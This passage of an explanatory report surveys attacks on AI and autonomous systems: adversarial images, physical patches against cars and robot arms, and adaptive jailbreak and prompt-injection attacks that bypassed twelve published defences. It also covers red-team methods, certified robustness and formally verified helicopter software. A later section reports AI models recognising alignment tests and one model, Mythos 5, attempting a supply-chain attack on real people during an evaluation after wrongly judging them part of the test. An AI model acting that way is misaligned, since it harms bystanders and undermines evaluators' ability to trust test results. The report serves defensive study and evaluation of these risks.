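An attacker who did not tamper with a system during development can still break in later. With an engineer's stolen password, an intruder could replace a tested model with an altered one, and the test results would then describe a model that is no longer running. Vassilev and colleagues leave it to other catalogues to cover conventional attacks on the computers that host a model, but these attacks subvert the system just as thoroughly.

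The usual check is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. If the running model's hash matches the tested model's, the two are the same. This does not help if the tested file already contained a backdoor, or if the intruder also controls the computer that reports the hash.

### Inputs built to be misread

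An attacker can deceive a system without altering it, by studying how it handles inputs and then creating one that it will handle wrongly. Examples include counterfeit satellite signals and prompt injection, in which an AI model treats text it reads as an instruction. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, most closely in image classifiers.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem its standard mathematical form. Let x be an image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is larger when the model's answer is worse. Ordinary training tries to make the average loss small:

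E[L(θ, x, y)]

where E is the average over images from normal use. To describe an attacker, let S be the set of changes they may make, for instance changing each pixel by at most ε. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ, with δ in S, that the model gets wrong although the right answer is still y. Training for resistance tries to make a different average small:

E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)], with the maximum taken over all δ in S

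The attacker picks the worst allowed change for each image, and the average is over the results.

Very small changes to an input can be enough to fool a classifier because their effects add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the total by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.004, so the classifier could look very stable in a test with random noise. Real networks are more complicated, but a basic attack on them works in a similar way. It calculates how the loss responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss.

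### Road signs and robot arms

Fooling a classifier by altering a physical object is harder than doing so by editing an image file. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out that a car's camera sees a road sign from varying distances and angles and in varying light, and may not register tiny changes in colour. The attacker can put stickers on the sign but cannot control the background, and printers do not reproduce colours exactly. The team therefore searched for one pattern that fooled the classifier on average over many real and simulated views. They confined the pattern to areas where it would pass for graffiti and penalised colours that a printer could not produce.

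Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier misclassified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The classifier was 91% accurate on ordinary test images. But the researchers had built it themselves and had full access to it when they designed the stickers.

Commercial cars have done better against attackers without that access. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published methods for hiding signs from cars on four vehicles from best-selling brands. They designed the stickers using public sign-recognition models because manufacturers keep theirs secret. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, but the other two worked every time.

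One likely reason for the failures is that these cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it. Stickers meant to hide a stop sign must therefore work every time the car could detect it, while a fake sign needs to work only once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. Stickers that work 84.8% of the time would hide the stop sign on all ten with probability 0.848¹⁰, or about 19%. A fake sign that works only 20% of the time would get into memory with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The real difference is probably smaller, because successive video frames are similar. A feature that protects against one attack can thus make another easier, and success rates against a classifier alone may be a poor guide to how the whole car behaves.

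*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, warns that errors can also grow as they pass from perception to planning and control. Robots that run on vision-language-action models are especially exposed because a single model turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a robot put a bottle into a pot in 72% of 50 trials, but in 12% when researchers used an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to mislead the model. Success on a second task fell from 58% to 8%.

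An attacker can also use a patch to stop and restart a robot. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a printed patch in the camera's view drove a robot arm to a chosen position and held it there. The arm went back to work when the researchers removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object lowered a robot's success rates by 14.3% to 18.6% even when only one of the robot's cameras could see it.

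The attacker may not need the victim's exact model either. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) describes patches designed on one set of simulated tasks that cut the success of OpenVLA, a public model, to 10% or less on that set and three others. Some patches produced visual features like those of a second robot arm, which the team calls a "phantom robot".

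A patch cannot change the joint angles that the robot's sensors measure, so the team used those angles to calculate where the arm should appear in the image and compared the result with where the model's visual features placed it. In simulation, the check detected the patches accurately, and masking the suspicious part of the image significantly improved the robot's success rate under attack. Tests on a real arm also supported the defence. The researchers then redesigned patches to evade the check, but these did less damage. An independent measurement like this might have exposed the deception at White Sands, though the defence depends on the opponent being unable to tamper with the joint sensors too.

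### Exploiting correct behaviour

An opponent can also exploit a system that nobody has altered, that reads its inputs correctly and that works as designed. Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so someone who enters wrong passwords for every employee can lock a company out of its own computers. If a driverless car always stops for pedestrians, anyone can hold it in place by standing in front of it.

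An opponent can use bait to use up a response that the defender needs elsewhere, as when cheap decoys draw an enemy's missiles. Suppose a security team can investigate 50 alerts a day and normally gets 40. An opponent triggers another 959 by breaking minor rules, then starts a real intrusion that triggers one more. If the team picks 50 of the 1,000 alerts at random, it has a 5% chance of investigating the real one that day. The alarm system has correctly reported every broken rule, but nearly all of its alerts are false alarms for serious intrusions.

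Vassilev and colleagues list a related attack on AI models, the energy-latency attack, which requires only the ability to send queries. The attacker aims to make the model slow or expensive to run, so the attack can succeed even if every answer is right.

Normal testing does not reveal these weaknesses, because testers compare a system's behaviour with its specification and the behaviour matches. Greater reliability can help the opponent, who needs the response to be predictable. Removing the response is often a bad idea, since a login system with no limit on attempts would let attackers guess passwords indefinitely. Designers can instead work out how much harm each automatic response would do if an opponent triggered it as often as they could, and then limit that harm. For example, a login system might impose a short delay after each wrong password and never lock the account.

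### What would reveal each attack

Most of the attacks in the NIST catalogue involve subversion, deception or the exploitation of correct behaviour. The main exception is privacy attacks, which extract training data or a copy of the model. These need not make a system fail, but an attacker can practise on a stolen copy. Backdoors usually combine subversion with a crafted input, because someone has to plant the behaviour and later supply the trigger. A defender can therefore try to stop them at either step.

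| Attack | What the opponent changes | Would normal testing reveal it? | What evidence would? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered compiler | The tool that builds the software | Almost never | A bit-for-bit match, or mismatch, with a version built through an independent compiler |
| Poisoned training data | A small number of training examples | Rarely, because the trigger is absent | Records of where the data came from, and a search for triggers in the finished model |
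| Supplier's backdoor | The weights, or the random numbers used in training | No, and for some models no efficient test can | Proof that the supplier ran the agreed training with random numbers it did not choose |
| Replacement after testing | The code or weights in use | No, because the tests covered an earlier version | A trustworthy comparison of the running files with the tested ones |
| Adversarial image | The pixels of an input | Rarely, even with random noise added | A search for the most harmful change within a stated limit |
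| Sticker or patch | An object that the camera sees | Rarely | Physical trials of the whole system with purpose-built patches, and a cross-check against another sensor during use |
| Counterfeit signal or planted instruction | A message that the system receives | No, if all test messages are genuine | Proof of who sent the message, or an independent source for the same information |
| Exploited correct behaviour | The events that the system responds to | No, because the response meets the specification | An estimate of what an opponent gains by triggering each response on purpose |

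## How is resistance to attack tested, and what does a passed test show?

People test a system's resistance to attack by attacking it, usually with a red team. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) uses NIST's definition of a red team as a group authorized to imitate what a potential adversary could do. A red team's result depends on how well it searched for inputs that make the system fail.

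### The steps of a sound test

Take a program that approves or rejects employees' expense claims. Its owner wants to know whether a dishonest employee could get a false claim paid. A sound test would go like this:

1. State the threat model. The opponent wants a false claim paid, has read the company's expenses policy, can change only the wording of the claim and the image of the receipt, and can submit about ten claims a month without attracting attention.
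2. Tell the red team how the program and its defences work.
3. Let the red team adapt, by showing it the result of each attempt before it plans the next.
4. Record the effort as well as the successes, including the number of attempts, the hours, the computing and the access that the red team had.
5. Repeat the test after every change to the program, its defences or what it has permission to do.

The second step is reasonable even though most employees don't know how the program works, because that information can leak without the owner finding out. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the opponent knows the design. An owner can measure how much protection the secrecy adds by running the test twice, once with the information and once without.

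Owners probably skip the last step, retesting after a change, most often because it is expensive and many changes look harmless. But a change that blocks one attack can help another, as happened with the cars that keep detected road signs in memory.

### Why fixed attack sets mislead

An easier method is to collect attacks that worked in the past, run them all, and report the share that succeed. This measures average performance over the list, not the worst case. The developers have usually seen the list too, so they can train a defence on it until the score is excellent, even if the defence has learned little more than to recognise those attacks.

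Fixed sets of attacks are useful, though a good score is much harder to interpret than a bad one. If an old attack succeeds, the system is certainly vulnerable, and rerunning the set after each update is a quick way to catch a weakness that has come back.

Even when an attack is computed separately for every input, the test can overstate a defence's strength if the attacker ignores how the defence works. The basic attack on image classifiers described earlier follows the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it. Almost any tiny change now leaves the output exactly the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But the classifier is no better than before, and changes large enough to cross a rounding boundary can still fool it.

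Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem throughout their field. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which defences cause it. Some break the gradient calculation, for example by rounding. Others add randomness, or pass the input through so many stages that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues developed a technique to overcome each, and circumvented seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year.

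When DARPA (2019) announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), it complained that existing defences protected only against particular attacks chosen in advance. DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, adds that researchers often measured robustness in simplistic ways that might have no bearing on security. GARD's researchers built Armory, a virtual platform where anyone can test a defence against known attacks in a set scenario and then change the scenario. DARPA (2021) reported that developers often expected a defence to work against a wide range of attacks, then found that even a minor deviation got past it.

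### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers who defend large language models later repeated the mistake. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules, and others to stop prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

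Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

- Gradient attacks adapt the method used on images to text. The team found them unreliable, because text cannot change by tiny amounts as a pixel can.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks use a language model that proposes prompts, receives a score for each and is trained to propose better ones.
- Search attacks keep the most promising prompts and have a language model produce variations on them.
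- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 entrants.

For each defence, the team chose the automated attack it thought most likely to work.

| Defence | How it should work | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
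| RPO | Adds a specially optimised instruction | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Search | Above 90% for each |
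| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a harmless task and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

Fixed attacks in a standard set of simulated tasks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. The contestants also beat every defence they faced, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting alone. On a selected group of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time.

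The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full information. Keeping the design secret reduced the attack's success rate by about 19 percentage points, but the defence still failed about three times in four.

Test designers often use another AI model to judge whether an attack worked, but an attack can fool that model too. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

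The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when they tested the detectors, they gave the attacker each detector's confidence score after every try. A real attacker may have neither, so the results don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. The researchers say they were testing whether each defence could hold, not how hard it was to break. They accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks, so a detector may still be worth installing on a system that attracts only casual attackers.

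The assumption about computing seems fair for a determined opponent. Modern encryption is safe because breaking it would take more computing than anybody has, but an opponent can pay for a day on rented machines if that is enough to break a defence. Combining several detectors did not stop the team's attacks.

### Success over repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt on a system succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

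1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, an opponent has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, about a 63% chance in 100 and about a 95% chance in 300. The dishonest employee with ten claims a month would need two and a half years to make 300 attempts, while a script attacking a public website might need a few minutes. A p of 1% could therefore be tolerable against the employee but far too high against the script.

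Real attempts are often not independent, so assuming that they are can make the estimated chance of success too high or too low. If the program always gives the same answer to the same claim, resubmitting a rejected claim 300 times achieves nothing. If the company investigates anyone who has had five claims rejected, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has only about a 5% chance of succeeding before the investigation.

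Or the weakness may be concentrated in one place. For example, a mistake in its settings might make the program approve every false claim from one department in a hundred and reject every false claim from the rest. Its average failure rate would be 1%. An employee in a department chosen at random would have a 1% chance of being in the weak one, and making more attempts wouldn't improve that chance. But a gang with a member in every department would get a false claim approved in its first round.

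An opponent who learns does better than the formula predicts. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, the second 2%, and so on up to 10% for the tenth, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 43%. With a constant 1% chance, it would be under 10%.

An attack success rate therefore means little without knowing how many attempts were made and what changed between them. One published attack on language models, as Nasr and colleagues describe it, sends the model 512 queries at each of 500 steps to write a suffix about 20 word-pieces long. If the suffix works, a researcher could accurately report either one success on one test case or one success in 256,000 queries. Similarly, the contestants' perfect score means that at least one of several hundred people succeeded each time, and does not measure how likely any particular person was to succeed.

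A system that withstands every attack in a test can still be vulnerable. By the rule of three, 300 independent attempts without a success are compatible with a success rate of 1% per attempt. At that rate, an opponent who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a defence is broken, but a failed one shows only that this attacker, with this knowledge and budget, did not succeed. Nasr and colleagues argue that, at best, an evaluation can "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

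Still, some failures are better evidence than others. GARD's repository includes what its researchers call test dummies, which are defences with known faults, so that people can practise finding them. An owner could use such dummies to find out how good a red team is. Suppose the owner starts out thinking it equally likely that a new system is weak or sound, and the red team then fails to break it. If that team breaks eight weak systems out of ten, the chance that the new one is weak falls from 50% to about 17%. If the team breaks only two out of ten, the chance falls only to about 44%. (The calculation assumes that nobody can break a sound system, and that the dummies are about as hard to break as a weak system in real use.)

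Test reports can give more informative measures of resistance than "passed", such as the time it took to break the system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 advanced AI systems. The UK government highlighted its finding that the institute's red team took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. The government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement, which would turn ten minutes into nearly seven hours. This is real progress, but the institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and almost anyone could afford seven hours of skilled work.

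The time needed to break a system also depends on who attacks it, so some analysts prefer to estimate the cost in money, which is easier to compare with what an attacker stands to gain. This estimate can mislead when an attack is easy to copy. If a universal jailbreak takes $5,000 of expert work to find and a thousand people use it, the cost is $5 per use.

A bounty tests the owner's estimate of a system's security by offering a standing prize to anyone who reports a way in. People will search only if they expect to gain by it. If the prize is $10,000 and a searcher thinks the chance of finding a weakness is one in ten, the search is worth up to $1,000 of effort. A criminal who has the same chance and would gain $1 million from the weakness could sensibly spend up to $100,000. An unclaimed bounty is therefore decent evidence that the system can resist opponents with modest aims, but poor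 evidence that it can resist rich ones, who in any case have no reason to report what they find.

Success curves, which show the share of targets broken after a given number of attempts or amount of money spent, probably give the most information. Both kinds of expenses program described above would have a reported failure rate of 1%, but after 100 tries the curve reaches 63% for the program with independent attempts and stays at 1% for the one with a weak department. The curves would show an owner that the program with the weak department needs one repair, while the other needs a limit on attempts or a better defence.

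### Red teams outside the laboratory

Laboratory attackers often control the data and can look inside the model, which an enemy on a battlefield may be unable to do. Most published tests also attack the model alone, without the rest of the machine. According to DARPA's *SABER*, a page on the agency's newer red-team programme, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The risks could be smaller than laboratory results suggest, as they were for most of the sticker attacks on commercial cars, or larger, because a real enemy can combine a sticker with a hacked data feed and a jammed radio.

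DARPA announced SABER, a 24-month programme, in March 2025. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation by the programme manager, describes two nine-month exercises. In one, a red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain. In the other, the red team tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The team may use physical objects, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. Experiments are held at the end of months one, three, six and nine, so the red team has time to learn from each.

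The plan scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its average speed without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for P and 0.25 each for T and C. An attack that cuts the vehicle's speed to 40% of normal, with T at 0.6 and C at 0.4, gives R = 1/0.45, or about 2.2. If the red team halves the time it needs to produce the same attack, R rises to 1/0.375, or about 2.7.

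That is a 20% improvement, which is what Bastian's plan requires by the third experiment. But the vehicle slowed no more than before. R is a sensible way to judge whether a red team is improving, and recording time and cost alongside damage is good practice. A commander deciding whether to send the vehicle out would want to know P, T and C separately.

The exercises are also limited in scope. DARPA's SABER *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) confines them to discriminative AI, the kind that recognises or classifies things, and excludes language models. Bastian's plan includes hacking and electronic warfare only where they make the AI itself go wrong. The attack at White Sands seems to fall outside the plan, because it deceived a GPS receiver, not an AI.

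### Systems that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. For most machines, a realistic test is enough to meet this assumption. But the most capable AI models can detect signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters most in tests for misalignment, where the model itself may be the adversary, pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

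In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

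The 96% figure limits what good behaviour in the test can establish, though it does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 test runs, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour at about 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 show how it acts without that suspicion, and the upper limit from those alone is about 7%. The 0.3% limit applies to real use if the model acts the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or if it suspects tests as often in real use as it did in the test runs.

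The important measurement is therefore how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The company examined the model's internal workings during automated audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Without an estimate of the effect on behaviour, it is hard to say how far to discount the audits' other results.

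An incident in July 2026 suggests that a model can behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that other people depend on, against real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

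Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that can mistake real people for simulated ones may behave just as badly outside a test. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test should not be given the same weight as evidence of alignment.

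Evaluators who cannot fully trust a model's good behaviour need other evidence for their conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely. The report acknowledged as limitations that covert capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believed.

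METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

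The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change during the process. These conditions are less worrying because the verdict was not flattering.

METR's agreement rests on the model's weakness as an opponent rather than the strength of the defence against it. That can be a good reason to accept a risk for now, but developers are working to make each new model more capable, so the reason needs checking again with every release. The check also depends on capability tests, and a model that recognised such a test could perform below its ability.

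## What can proof and system design guarantee?

A red team can try only some of the inputs an opponent might send, but a proof can cover all of them if someone can describe those inputs exactly and define what counts as a failure. In the earlier notation, the proof shows that w is 0 for a stated set A. The definition is the hard part for a learned model, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels are pictures of a stop sign. Researchers therefore usually prove only that the model's answer will stay the same if the input changes by less than a certain amount.

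### Certificates for image classifiers

Even this narrower claim is difficult to prove by examining a neural network directly. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such proofs, an exact check of a common type of network is an NP-complete problem, so the work can become unmanageable as the network grows. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by putting the network inside a vote:

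1. Take any classifier and an image.
2. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise changes every pixel value by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. Have the classifier label every noisy copy. The most common label, A, becomes the answer.
4. Use the votes to estimate p_A, the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the label A, and p_B, the probability that it gives the runner-up.
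5. Calculate the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No change shorter than 0.64 to the image can alter the answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

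The method works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the votes cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that, with two labels, a change of length d can reduce the share of votes for A from p_A to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.3 could reduce A's share from 90% to about 75%, and one of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, where the answer may flip. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

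Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Cohen and colleagues labelled 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. This took 110 seconds per image on a large collection of photographs, while an answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The program abstains when the vote is close, so an attacker can make it abstain by finding a change that splits the vote almost evenly.

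### How much do the certificates cover?

A radius of 0.64 covers only small changes to an image. In the earlier example of a simple classifier, the attacker shifted each of 150,000 pixel values by 0.01. That shift is hard to see, but its length is 0.01 × √150,000, or about 3.9, six times the certified radius. If a sticker covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of their three colour values by half the range, the length of the change is about 43. The certificate covers neither attack. It also does not cover a rotated sign or a different camera angle, unless the pixels change very little.

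Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and can also certify to a given radius. The usual hard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares several recent versions of smoothing on ImageNet. Each version first cleans up the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise.

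| Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 | Certified at radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original smoothing (2019), best noise level for each radius | 57–67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model and one noise level | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Multiscale, with two noise levels | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing, with a noise level chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

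The 0% results from sampling. With 10,000 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote can certify a radius of only about 3.2σ, which is 1.6 at the σ of 0.5 used here. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Dual smoothing tries to reduce this conflict by training a second model to pick the noise level and then certifying that choice as well. It scores reasonably well at all three radii, though it isn't the best at any of them.

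Another method gives certificates with no sampling error. A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by a distance d never moves its scores by more than L × d. If the winning label leads the runner-up by a margin M, no change smaller than M/(L√2) can alter the answer. When L is 1 and the lead is 0.5, this radius is about 0.35. A large lead is little evidence of robustness if L is unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's lead on one image fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

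Building an accurate network with a small, known L is difficult. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes one with two billion parameters, far more than earlier networks of this kind. On ImageNet, it reached 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1.0 reached 22.4% at that radius and labelled only 41.0% of unaltered photographs correctly. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that anyone has certified this way at comparable radii.

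At radius 1.0, the best of these methods correctly labels and certifies about half of the photographs, so an opponent who can choose the photograph will choose one from the other half. A change of length 1.0 is a modest attack that could alter 100 pixels by 25 out of 255 steps of brightness.

A system's true resistance to attack may be higher than its certified figure. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 59% to 82% for a program that detects network intrusions. Attacks designed on a different model failed against 91% to 100% of the samples the program had classified correctly. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the certified figures also count the program's ordinary mistakes. An attacker who adapts to the program would probably succeed more often than those fixed attacks, but less often than the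 certificates allow.

Smoothing can be too slow for practical use. Dual smoothing took about 23 seconds to certify each small image on a powerful graphics card, while a car approaching a junction has a second or two to respond. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that cuts certification time nearly tenfold, partly by replacing much of the sampling with calculation.

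Two further limits would remain even if certification were instant and the radii were large. First, a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is right. As Brau and colleagues point out, if a classifier is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it will give similar images the same wrong answer. Second, the program that issues certificates can contain errors. Brau and colleagues describe a team that formally verified one such program and found serious flaws in an earlier one. In a demonstration, the flawed program certified a classifier on 98.42% of a standard set of handwritten digits, although the classifier had adversarial examples within the certified distance for an even larger share of the digits.

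### Proving software correct: the HACMS helicopter

Conventional software suits proof better than learned models do, because engineers can write down what it is supposed to do. In formal verification, a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof that a program meets such a specification. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, DARPA tested how far formal verification could protect real vehicles. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself.

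*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the engineers' account, reports that in 2013 a red team broke into the original helicopter's software and could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere. In February 2017 the red team attacked the rebuilt helicopter during a flight in Arizona, using hostile camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attackers took over some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. According to DARPA (2025), two test pilots were on board and could not tell the difference between flying this version and the old one, so the added resistance did not obviously reduce normal performance.

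The proofs concern seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is the small central part of an operating system that decides which program may use which memory and devices. Researchers proved, among other things, that:

- everything the kernel does agrees with its specification;
- no program can ever gain more access than the system's access policy gives it;
- no program can alter or read another's data without permission.

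For one family of processors, the proofs extend to the compiled program that the machine runs, so there is no need to trust the compiler, which Thompson's attack exploited.

The engineers used the kernel to separate the parts of the helicopter's remaining software, which they did not prove correct. The original mission computer, which handled the camera and the radio link to the ground, ran as one large program on Linux, so a weakness in any part exposed the whole program. Boeing's engineers first moved that program into a virtual machine, a sealed software imitation of a computer, and then split it up. They rewrote the communications, encryption and mission management as separate components and left the camera software, which they expected to have weaknesses, in its own Linux virtual machine. Only a few narrow channels connected the parts.

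For the flight test, the engineers gave the red team all the code and documentation, access to all external communications, and full administrator control of the camera's virtual machine, to simulate an attack that had already succeeded against the weakest part. From there the red team could send false data to the mission manager, which checked it. The team could not break into any other component. In earlier rounds, testers from two outside firms attacked the quadcopter's software at the end of each 18-month phase. Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016) reported that the testers had not yet broken into anything the HACMS team had built.

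HACMS is unusually good evidence because it combines proof with attacks by a red team, whose members look for mistakes in the proof's assumptions. The proof also covers inputs that they never thought of. It assumes that the hardware behaves as modeled and that the encryption is strong. The engineers excluded radio jamming, attempts to overwhelm the link to the ground, and timing channels, through which one program can learn a secret by measuring how long another takes. The argument connecting the theorems about the kernel to the security of the whole helicopter was still informal.

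The proofs also provide little assurance against deception. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that the project's autopilot software was protected against malformed messages, but not against harmful messages that are well formed and allowed by the communication rules. This matters for the Little Bird because it can steer by its camera. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that the camera can lock on to a spot on the ground and calculate its coordinates, which the helicopter then circles. False coordinates in the proper format break no rule about memory or access, and neither do counterfeit GPS signals, so a fully verified Hornet Mini could still have fallen at White Sands.

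That autopilot was not widely used by 2025. The seL4 kernel has been adopted more widely, and Collins Aerospace (2025) has completed a first integration of the kernel with its aircraft mission software.

### A simple controller that can take over

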